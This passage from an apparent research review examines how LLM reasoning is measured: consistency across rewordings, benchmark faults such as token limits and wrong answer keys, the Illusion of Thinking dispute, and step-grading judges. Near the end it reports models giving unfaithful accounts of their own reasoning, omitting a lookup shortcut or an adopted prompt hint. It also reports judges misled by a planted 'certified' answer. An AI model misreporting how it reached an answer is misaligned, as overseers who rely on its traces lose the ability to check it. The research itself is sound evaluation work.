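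The simplest rules concern pairs of letters that are rare in English. One task is to write a story in a language built from a list of such pairs. The control task is to write an ordinary English story, with the same list in the prompt. If models merely repeated the prompt's contents, both tasks should produce many rare pairs. In GPT-4o's typical output, rare pairs made up 57% of letter pairs in the language task and 0.2% in the control. OLMo and Qwen in thinking mode showed a similar contrast. Llama did not reliably distinguish the two tasks.

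Another rule requires the model to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb and mark it with the ending -qw. Neighbouring verbs in ordinary text are usually related in meaning. When the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated to the original, the pairs became less similar in meaning for all five settings.

The hardest tasks, which have answer keys, are translations between two invented systems. In the first system, -qw marks the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the second, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. To translate a past-tense verb, the model has to replace -qw with -jx. If it copies the ending, the verb becomes future tense. This task combines about 15 such requirements, including vocabulary, word order and family relations. A harder one has about 17 and requires an answer written mostly in digits and punctuation, with no characters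 from the prompt.

Qwen in thinking mode sometimes matched an answer key exactly. That counts against pure surface matching because the familiar continuation is wrong at so many points. Copying produces the wrong tenses, and the harder task has no text to copy. Luck is also unlikely, because even a model with a 50% chance of meeting each of 15 requirements would meet them all only about once in 33,000 attempts. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 characteristic strings from the prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. The search can't rule out that some model saw the rules, but it makes recall improbable.

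Success was limited, though. On the harder translation, the researchers scored each output's similarity to the key from 0 to 1. The median score was 0.65 for Qwen in thinking mode, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. The models also generally did worse when a task prevented them from using familiar forms in familiar ways, which fits the results with disguised sums.

Zimmerman and colleagues say they do not claim to demonstrate reasoning. A few exact translations prove that a model can sometimes represent what a rule means and apply it. These translations don't show that it does so reliably, or that it can choose which rule to use, as it would have to in a proof or a word problem. The prompt supplies every rule, so the task leaves out most of the search that a hard problem requires. The outputs also can't show how the model represented the rules internally.

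Several of these studies tested GPT-4o. Together, their results show that it could follow new rules with ordinary success when nothing competed with them, but often failed when a famous puzzle or a familiar question did. A model can therefore rely partly on meaning and partly on wording.

### Consistency across wordings

All these studies used models released by 2025. Newer models have done much better, at least on trick questions. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions, some with deliberately misleading wording. Nine people averaged 83.7%, and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. Its makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model tested. When models score this close to people on average, it is more useful to test whether they succeed every time.

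Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measure this by asking each question in several equivalent ways. Let A be the share of wordings of a question that a model answers correctly. If the model gets k wordings at random, then

chance that all k succeed = A^k

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − A)^k

Testing a model on several wordings of each question gives two scores, the share of questions it solves in every wording and the share it solves in at least one. Suppose one model always solves 60 out of 100 questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question in 60% of its wordings. Both average 60%. With five randomly chosen wordings per question, the first model gets 60% on both scores. The second solves only about 8% of questions in all five wordings, but about 99% in at least one. A standard benchmark uses one wording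 per question and could give both models the same score.

Real models differ in this way too. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same average on the MMLU knowledge test, but Llama 3 was 10 points ahead when a model had to answer all five wordings of a question correctly and 9 points behind when one correct answer was enough. A typical model's result depended on the wording for 37% of the MMLU questions.

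Some of this could be randomness, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers switched between right and wrong more often when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% with rewording and 6.6% with repetition. A language model wrote the rewordings, and human annotators agreed with the checks of whether they kept the original meaning in about 97% of cases, so changes in meaning can explain only a little of the gap.

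Most of the models in this study answered without a long reasoning trace, but written reasoning doesn't necessarily make answers more consistent. Turning on thinking mode in Qwen3 models lowered their average MMLU accuracy by 3 points and the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers applied a similar standard to leading models in November 2026. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

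The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, from a model Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they seldom failed because they lacked the ability entirely.

Requiring a model to answer every variant of a question correctly is a better test of whether it has the right rule than scoring a single version, because wrong methods rarely work every time. A blind guess among four options succeeds 25% of the time, but four guesses in a row all succeed only 0.4% of the time. The rule a question is meant to test works on every variant, while a shortcut that solves the original may fail on a variant that removes the cue it depends on.

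A consistent model can still be wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes a mathematics problem that Qwen3-8B got wrong even though its answers to altered versions were highly consistent. A model can also answer consistently by using a shortcut. The keyword rule for word problems, for example, would give the same answer to every variant if only the names changed.

Occasional slips could explain most of the drop from about 97% to 86%, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the leading models used faulty rules. A model that succeeds on 97% of tries, with errors falling at random, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97^4). To tell random slips from sensitivity to wording, an evaluator would have to check whether the errors cluster on particular variants, as Faghih and colleagues did when they compared rewording with repetition.

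The 86% also isn't an estimate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. They wanted questions on which failure would look absurd, and discarded the many that every model answered reliably.

### When the model misreads the picture

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam. Another of its questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model could pick the right letters and still fail because it mistook a yellow letter for white. If it saw the colour correctly in a variant with a different layout, its answers would look inconsistent even though it used the same rule each time.

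Extra reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text, which fits this explanation. If the model has misperceived a letter's colour, thinking longer about the letter's position can't correct that. But 73% is a share of the errors, not the error rate on questions with pictures, so it depends partly on how many questions have pictures and how hard those questions are.

Giving a model an accurate description of a picture can help separate errors in perception from errors in reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026) did this with physics and geometry problems that models had failed. With checked captions, the models solved a substantial share of the problems, so they had probably misread those diagrams. They still failed others, which suggests faulty reasoning. A caption can also make a problem easier by singling out the details that matter, so this method may misclassify some failures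 to pick out relevant details as errors in perception.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily. The paper treats a low score as evidence of a gap in ability but not of its cause. It argues that researchers have to run a training experiment to find out whether more training data would close the gap.

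## Measurement faults that look like reasoning failures

Models can lose points through faults in the test as well as through their own mistakes, such as misreading a picture. An evaluator may cut a response short, extract the wrong answer from it, ask a question with two defensible answers, or grade a correct answer against a wrong answer key. In each case, a model can lose the point even if its steps are sound. When a test has few items, chance can also produce differences that look like a pattern.

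### Output limits

Evaluators set a maximum number of tokens per response. A response that reaches the limit before the final answer usually counts as wrong, even if its steps up to that point are sound.

*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) reports a case where a token limit made a model appear to reason badly. Its Novel Operator Test uses ZENT, which is XOR under an invented name. With a limit of 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on five-step XOR chains and 44% on ZENT chains of the same length. The ZENT score rose to 100% when the limit was raised to 2,048 tokens, so the gap was not evidence that an unfamiliar name disrupts reasoning.

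The low limit hurt the ZENT score more because GPT-4o's responses were longer on ZENT. With the higher limit, they averaged 187 tokens on XOR and 357 on ZENT. The ZENT responses varied so little in length (a standard deviation of 35 tokens) that the low limit must have cut off nearly all of them. The 44% therefore suggests that the scoring program picked up a stray "True" or "False" from the unfinished text, which would be right about half the time.

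Some long responses would be wrong even with a higher token limit. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that small reasoning models did worse at mathematics under lower limits, and that published evaluations of such models used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. But longer responses were also more often wrong, even among those that ended well short of the limit. A model may write more because a problem is hard for it, so length alone doesn't show that the limit caused a failure.

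### Answer extraction and prompt format

Exact-match scoring can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "five" when the answer key is "5".

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models through two evaluation programs, using the same hardware and settings. One model, S1.1-7B, scored 22.2% on the 2024 AIME with the first program and 17.7% with the second, while another model scored 26.6% with both. The programs differ in their prompts, how they run the model, and how they extract answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extraction. S1.1-7B's gap is also only about four answers out of 90, since the AIME has 30 questions and each score is an average of three runs.

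The prompt's format also affects scores. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each message. When Hochlehnert and colleagues left these markers out, the models' scores fell, although the questions hadn't changed.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong keys

Some questions have no single right answer. A GSM8K problem that Vendrow and colleagues found begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". Other questions have a clear answer, but the answer key is wrong. In one problem from SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems, you have 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and 86 candies. The problem asks how many bags of cookies you have, but the key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag, so a model that correctly answers 14 is marked wrong.

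Vendrow and colleagues audited samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model had "failed". They corrected wrong keys, removed badly written questions, and called the results platinum benchmarks. From 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected the key of one more. (That is 9%, though their introduction puts the error rate at 5%.)

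| Benchmark | Average errors per model before | After | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

The last column may make the models look better than they are, because a model that failed a faulty question may have reasoned badly as well. The audit also misses any faulty question on which every model matched the key.

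Removing the faulty questions made the real failures easier to see. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the Russians blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but then answered "the blockade". Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models failed more than 85% of similar questions.

Answer keys are harder to check when few people can solve the questions. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the source of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers, Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. They kept 79 questions for their experiment and corrected the keys of 14. A solver that answered all 79 correctly would have scored only 82% against the original keys. The researchers had selected text-only questions that need several steps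 and have an exact answer, so the whole exam may have a different error rate.

They dropped other questions as ambiguous. One used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles, and the answer key uses 10 million. But 1 million is equally standard, and a model that picks it gets no credit. Three more questions described imaginary universes too loosely to determine an answer.

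A wrong answer key can also raise a score. A model that gives the same wrong answer as the key has either made the same mistake as the question's author or seen the key in training, and it should not get credit in either case.

### Small samples

If a model's true accuracy is p and it attempts n independent items, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 90% score on 50 items is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.042, or about 4 points. If two scores like this come from separate sets of items, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or about 6 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation only when the gap reaches about 12 points, so scores of 90% and 86% are weak evidence of any real difference.

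At depth 5 of the Novel Operator Test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on 50 XOR chains and 96% on 50 ZENT chains, a difference of two answers. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Rao and colleagues report the 100% with a margin of error of zero, because their formula gives zero for any perfect score. That margin is too small, since a model with a true accuracy of 94% would still get all 50 right about one time in 20.

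Testing both conditions on the same items prevents one condition from getting an easier set by luck. Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 items right with familiar names and 40 right with new names. If the two conditions use unrelated items, the standard error of this 10-point difference is about 7 points. If they use the same items, only the items whose result changed contribute to the difference. If five items go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the standard error falls to about 4 points. If nine go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, it stays at about 7 points.

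Rao and colleagues drew separate random chains for XOR and ZENT, although they could have used identical chains and changed only the name.

Repeated runs reduce the noise in a model's answers. On the 2024 AIME, one question is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests that small. How much this helps depends on the model. If it always solves the same 60 of 100 questions, every run gives the same score, and the standard error of that score as an estimate of accuracy on similar questions stays at 4.9 points. If it has a 60% chance of solving each question, ten runs reduce the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.5.

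Ten runs on 50 questions give a less precise score than one run on 500 questions. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated attempts at the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller if they pair results by question and average over runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers use both methods and publish standard errors with their scores.

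### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Several of these faults came up in a public dispute about puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper from June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers along a line and rearranging stacks of blocks.

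A program checked every move. The models had up to 64,000 tokens per response and 25 attempts at each size. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but accuracy began to collapse across the models at seven or eight (127 or 255 moves). Near that point the models began to write shorter traces, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

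In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the collapse came from the experiment's design. The clearest fault was in River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the original study counted such cases as failures.

The objection about output length was weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token response can fit the solution for 12 disks but not 13. An early draft of the reply assumed that models list all their moves again at each step, which put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen corrected this, and then argued that models stop before they reach the limit. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

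Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is also a textbook exercise, so a model could recall it without being able to carry out the moves.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because models mostly failed River Crossing starting at three pairs, a version that takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the output limit to explain it.

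An early first mistake is consistent with compounding errors, since even a small constant error rate per move would often cause one long before the end. But a constant rate can't easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks and failed before the 50th move with twelve.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single response had to be long. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. In River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. These results, from ten trials per setting on one model,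 support Lawsen on River Crossing with six or more pairs and Shojaee and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi.

Researchers still disagree about what the remaining failures mean. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models had the right plan but failed to execute it, since they followed it correctly for many moves. The result with the supplied algorithm fits this reading, because supplying an algorithm is little help to a model that already has one and makes mistakes in applying it. Shojaee and colleagues consider executing logical steps part of reasoning, so for them the same result counts against the models. The design used in *LEAD* (2026) could narrow the disagreement. It supplies the strategy and makes the model write both its move and the resulting position, so a grader can tell whether the model chose a bad move or lost track of the disks.

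In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops in accuracy. They argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. That doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles without any change in method.

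In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time, and always gave them the correct earlier terms so that errors could not carry over. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the number of earlier terms grew, and it collapsed sooner for smaller models than for frontier ones. The collapse largely disappeared when the models could write and run code. To find each new term, a model has to cancel out the effect of all the earlier ones, so later steps require more calculation. The models may therefore have known what to do but made calculation errors, which fits Sinha and colleagues' account.

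### Checks before calling a low score a reasoning failure

An evaluator can rule out most of these faults with a few checks:

1. Count the responses that reached the output limit, and rerun them with a higher one.
2. Read the ends of some of the wrong responses, and compare the answer the model stated with the one the program extracted.
3. Have an expert solve the questions that strong models failed, without seeing the key. Questions on which the models agree with one another but not with the key should come first.
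4. Use a solver to confirm that every generated puzzle has a solution, and make sure that the prompt and the grader set the same goal. (Lawsen points out that the blocks prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the grader accepted any valid one.)
5. Run both conditions on the same items several times, and calculate the standard error from questions rather than attempts.
6. Find the first wrong step in a sample of failed traces. A wrong step well before the output limit is a real mistake, though it may be a slip in execution rather than a faulty plan.
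7. Check some of the right answers in the same way, because correcting only the failures can only raise the score.

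## Whether the steps themselves can be graded

To find the first wrong step in a trace, an evaluator needs a grader that can recognise it. The grader can be a human expert, a judge model, a model trained to score steps, or a program that checks formal proofs. For the shop that receives 12 boxes of 8 cups, with 5 cups broken, a trace might have two steps, 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 + 5 = 101.

| Grader | Input | Output for this trace |
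|---|---|---|
| Human expert | The problem and the trace, often with a reference solution | Step 2 is the first error |
| Judge model | The problem, the trace and marking rules, sometimes with the answer key | A verdict, the number of the first wrong step and a short reason |
| Step-scoring model | The problem and the steps so far | A score for each step, such as 0.98 and 0.05 |
| Proof checker | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Rejection at the line that fails |

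Experts, judge models and step-scoring models can grade steps written in ordinary prose, but they all make mistakes. A proof checker is far more reliable, but it only works once someone has translated the problem and the argument into its formal language.

### Expert labels and ProcessBench

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of step grading. It collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open-weight models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct if they found no errors. They stopped at the first error because the steps after it are hard to judge. For example, if a model works out x as 2 when it should be 3, its next step may apply algebra correctly to the wrong number.

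Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers brought in up to two more to get three matching verdicts. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed. The experts had reference solutions but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. Among the remaining solutions, the first three experts agreed on 96% of the flawless ones in school arithmetic, but on only 48% of the flawed ones in Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

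Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% contained an error on school arithmetic problems, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These rates depend on the marking rules, since the experts also counted missing conditions and justifications as errors. They may not apply to current models, because the solutions came from models released in 2024 or earlier.

Zheng and colleagues then tested automatic graders on the same task. Their score combines a, the share of flawed solutions in which the grader located the first error, with b, the share of flawless solutions it passed:

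F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

A grader that passes nearly everything gets a low F1 score. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed every flawless solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. The plain average of those two rates is 58%, but the model's F1 is 27%.

Judge models did better than step-scoring models. Across the four sets, the best existing step scorer averaged 42.1%, while GPT-4o averaged 61.9% and o1-mini 87.9%. Zheng and colleagues partly attribute the step scorers' lower averages to how developers label the training data. To avoid paying experts, developers often have a model continue from each step several times and use the share of continuations that reach the right answer as the step's label. If six of eight continuations recover from a wrong step, that step gets a label of 0.75. A step scorer they trained on human labels averaged 56.5%.

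Reading the steps can also help when nobody has the answer. A common check in that case is to sample several answers and trust the most frequent one. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) gives an example in which a model asked for an actor's nationality answered "American" four times and "Canadian" once, and the majority was wrong. A method that also compared the reasoning in the five responses predicted wrong answers better than counting votes, but only by an average of 5.1% in F1, and the tests used older models.

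### Graders that know the answer

Evaluators often give judge models the answer key along with the trace. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tests whether the key helps judges check the steps. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, which gave 237 traces. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer but an error in the steps, and 83 had a wrong answer.

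Eight judge models looked for the first false step in each trace. They did this without the answer, with the answer labelled as unverified, and with the answer certified as correct. The prompt with the certified answer also included a warning that a right answer can follow a false step.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed traces a judge flags and the share of sound traces it passes. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one.

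A checker that ignored the steps and flagged exactly the traces with wrong answers would have done better than that average. It would have caught 83 of the 107 flawed traces (77.6%) and passed all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

The judges' improvement also came largely from comparing each trace's final answer with the certified one. When given the certified answer, they flagged about 30 percentage points more of the traces with wrong answers. Among the 24 flawed traces with right answers, the share they flagged fell by about 8 points (95% confidence interval from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise). There is therefore no evidence that the certified answer helped them find those errors, but 24 traces are too few to establish that it made them worse at it. Across all traces with right answers, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

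The judges behind these averages performed very differently. Without the answer, DeepSeek-V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of all traces, so it caught nearly every flawed one but passed only 8% of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.844.

### Swapping the certified answer

Yeadon and colleagues then changed only the answer that the prompt certified as correct. They gave seven of the judges 82 traces with wrong answers, and the prompt certified each trace's wrong answer. The share of traces the judges flagged was 66 points lower than when the prompt certified the true answer, and 39 points lower than when it gave no answer.

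In 177 cases, a judge correctly identified the first false step when it had no answer to compare. The same judge passed the trace in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

The opposite swap made judges report errors in sound traces. For 50 of these traces, the prompt labeled as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share of traces flagged as having errors rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the judge blamed a step in the middle of the argument rather than the conclusion.

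A judge should be less suspicious of a trace whose answer matches a reliable key, since 45% of all 237 traces contained an error but only 16% of the 154 with right answers did. But a matching answer does not justify withdrawing an objection to a particular false step. Benchmark keys are sometimes wrong, so judges can also make these mistakes when nobody has planted a false answer.

### How firm the labels are

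The weakest part of the study is the reference standard for individual steps. Physicists labelled 174 of the traces, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 separately labelled all of them through several rounds of debate. On traces that both groups labelled, the physicists and the models agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. When both named a first wrong step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with about 15% by chance. The lead author settled disagreements without knowing which group had proposed which label, and those decisions set the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed traces with right answers.

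Some of this disagreement is hard to avoid. Two neighbouring steps can both be defensible choices for the first error, and readers differ over whether a false start counts. Doubtful labels probably lowered the judges' scores for locating errors, but they don't explain why having the answer helped. Across all flawed traces, the judges located the first error 26% of the time without the answer and 38% with it. On the 19 traces where both arms and the final label named the same step, they located it 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it.

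A more serious problem is that the labelling process also used the correct answers. If a right answer makes a judge model less likely to notice a subtle error, it may have done the same to the labellers, and the true number of flawed traces with right answers could be higher than 24. The swap on wrong-answer traces is safer because it depends mainly on whether the final answer was wrong, and the two arms rarely differed on that.

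### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, avoided much of this uncertainty by planting the flaws themselves. Their dataset, VAIR (short for Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), contains 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems. All have the expected answer and one of four flaws:

- The solution relies on a fact that the researchers deleted from the question.
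- The steps are in a random order.
- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular, usually in pompous academic language.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on VAIR. The table compares five of them with 195 American adults who used the same marking scheme.

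| Grader | Share of VAIR solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People | 74.5% |

The comparison with people isn't exact. The people graded only school arithmetic, while the models also graded competition problems and did worse on those. The people also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. A grader that deducts marks more freely will catch more flaws even if it doesn't read more carefully.

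Training models to score steps did not solve the problem, since three such models and a fourth built for grading caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flaws. The best one caught 91% of the circular arguments but only 49% of the missing steps. Sun and colleagues suspect the cause is the automatic labels that Zheng and colleagues criticised. A strong model that continues from a solution with a gap will often fill the gap and reach the right answer, so the step after the gap is labelled as good.

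### Whether a missing step is an error

In one VAIR problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The altered solution shows that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the answer, 25 miles, without showing the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 detected the omission but treated it as minor and the subtraction as implied.

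Many teachers might do the same, and the people in the study were close to chance on solutions with a missing step. The instructions give graders little help. They list "logical leaps" among the faults that lower a grade, but only one of the six worked examples leaves out a step, and its explanation attributes the low grade to made-up premises. Researchers also differ on whether to count a missing justification as an error. ProcessBench does, while Yeadon and colleagues count one only if it leads to a false claim.

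So part of the measured gap may be a disagreement about marking, but this can explain at most 228 failures per model, because VAIR has only 228 solutions with a missing step. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 solutions, so at least 256 of those must have had some other flaw. Claude Fable 5 gave full marks to about 166 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 211, so missing steps could in principle account for every failure by these two models.

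The scrambled solutions are better evidence of poor grading, because a scrambled solution gets 1 out of 3 in one of the worked examples. GPT-5.4 still gave full marks to a scrambled solution about a man watching a 52-hour show. It recalculated each number, found them all correct, and wrote only that the order was "not ideal". Some of the steps use results that appear only later, so a reader would have to rearrange them to get a sound argument.

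People can disagree even about whether an argument is circular. In another problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The altered solution cites invented principles, then asserts that 20 is the only number of trucks that makes 60 when added to twice as many cars. GPT-6 Astra accepted this as equivalent to t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues object that the solution never contained that equation. But it does give the same condition in words, and 20 satisfies it.

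### Evidence from inside the graders

Sun and colleagues argue that a right answer biases models towards accepting the steps before it. They tested this with activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. They started with flawed solutions that reached the right answer and that four open-weight models had accepted, then made copies with the final answer raised by 1. They ran each model on an altered copy, saved its internal state at the answer, and inserted that state into a run on the original solution. The text still contained the right answer, but the model processed it as if it were wrong.

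The models then rejected 52% to 86% of the solutions they had accepted before, similar to what happened when the researchers just changed the answer in the text.

The experiment shows that the answer affects the verdict, but some effect is appropriate, since a solution with a wrong answer deserves to lose marks whether or not the grader has read the steps. The change in verdict therefore doesn't show that the models had detected the planted flaw and passed the solution anyway because its answer was right. After patching, a judge model classified more of the models' written evaluations as identifying and penalising a flaw. But some of those evaluations may have objected mainly to the answer, and the judge's classifications matched human ones in only 75% of cases.

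Sun and colleagues also trained a probe to tell sound solutions from flawed ones using GPT-oss-20B's internal state. The probe was about 89% accurate on solutions the model had graded correctly, but did worse than chance on flawed solutions the model had accepted. They take this as a sign that a right answer corrupts the model's representation of valid reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity, since the two always match in the correctly graded solutions it was trained on. It would then be wrong whenever the verdict was wrong. A second probe, whose training included flawed solutions that the model had accepted, still did no better than about chance on them. This is stronger evidence that the model did not clearly represent those flaws.

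### Valid steps and faithful steps

Even a perfect step grader could show only that a trace is valid, not that it accurately describes how the model computed its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined the network found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. That method is valid, so a step grader would have no reason to object, but the model's description left out the lookup table.

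Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful explanation. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every important cause, and they must be sound. Barez and colleagues first say that soundness isn't strictly necessary, because a model may really have reasoned badly, but then treat all four requirements as jointly necessary. It seems better to leave soundness out, since an accurate report of a bad argument is still faithful.

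Tests of faithfulness usually change something and observe the result. In one that Barez and colleagues cite, researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues concede that such tests can overstate how often traces are unfaithful.

The distinction matters because many researchers rely on traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues found that, of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, 21.7% relied on the trace as an account of the model's internal computation, in their methods or in arguments about safety. This figure is an estimate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

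Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, insert stray words into a question and search for the ones that most disrupt a model's explanation while its answer stays correct. In their example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. After the researchers inserted several fragments, including "amps-bal" before "and Jessica", DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 16, but its explanation then counted 2 more balloons for someone called Amps-bal and got 18.

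Jiang and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that correct answers often hide explanations that did not produce them. But they had the model answer first and explain afterwards, so that they could study the explanation separately, and an explanation written after the answer could not have produced it. Their results therefore don't show that a trace written before the answer is equally disconnected from it. In the balloon example, the damaged sentence could also mean that Amps-bal and Jessica have two balloons each, which would make 18 a reasonable count.

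### Solving without visible steps

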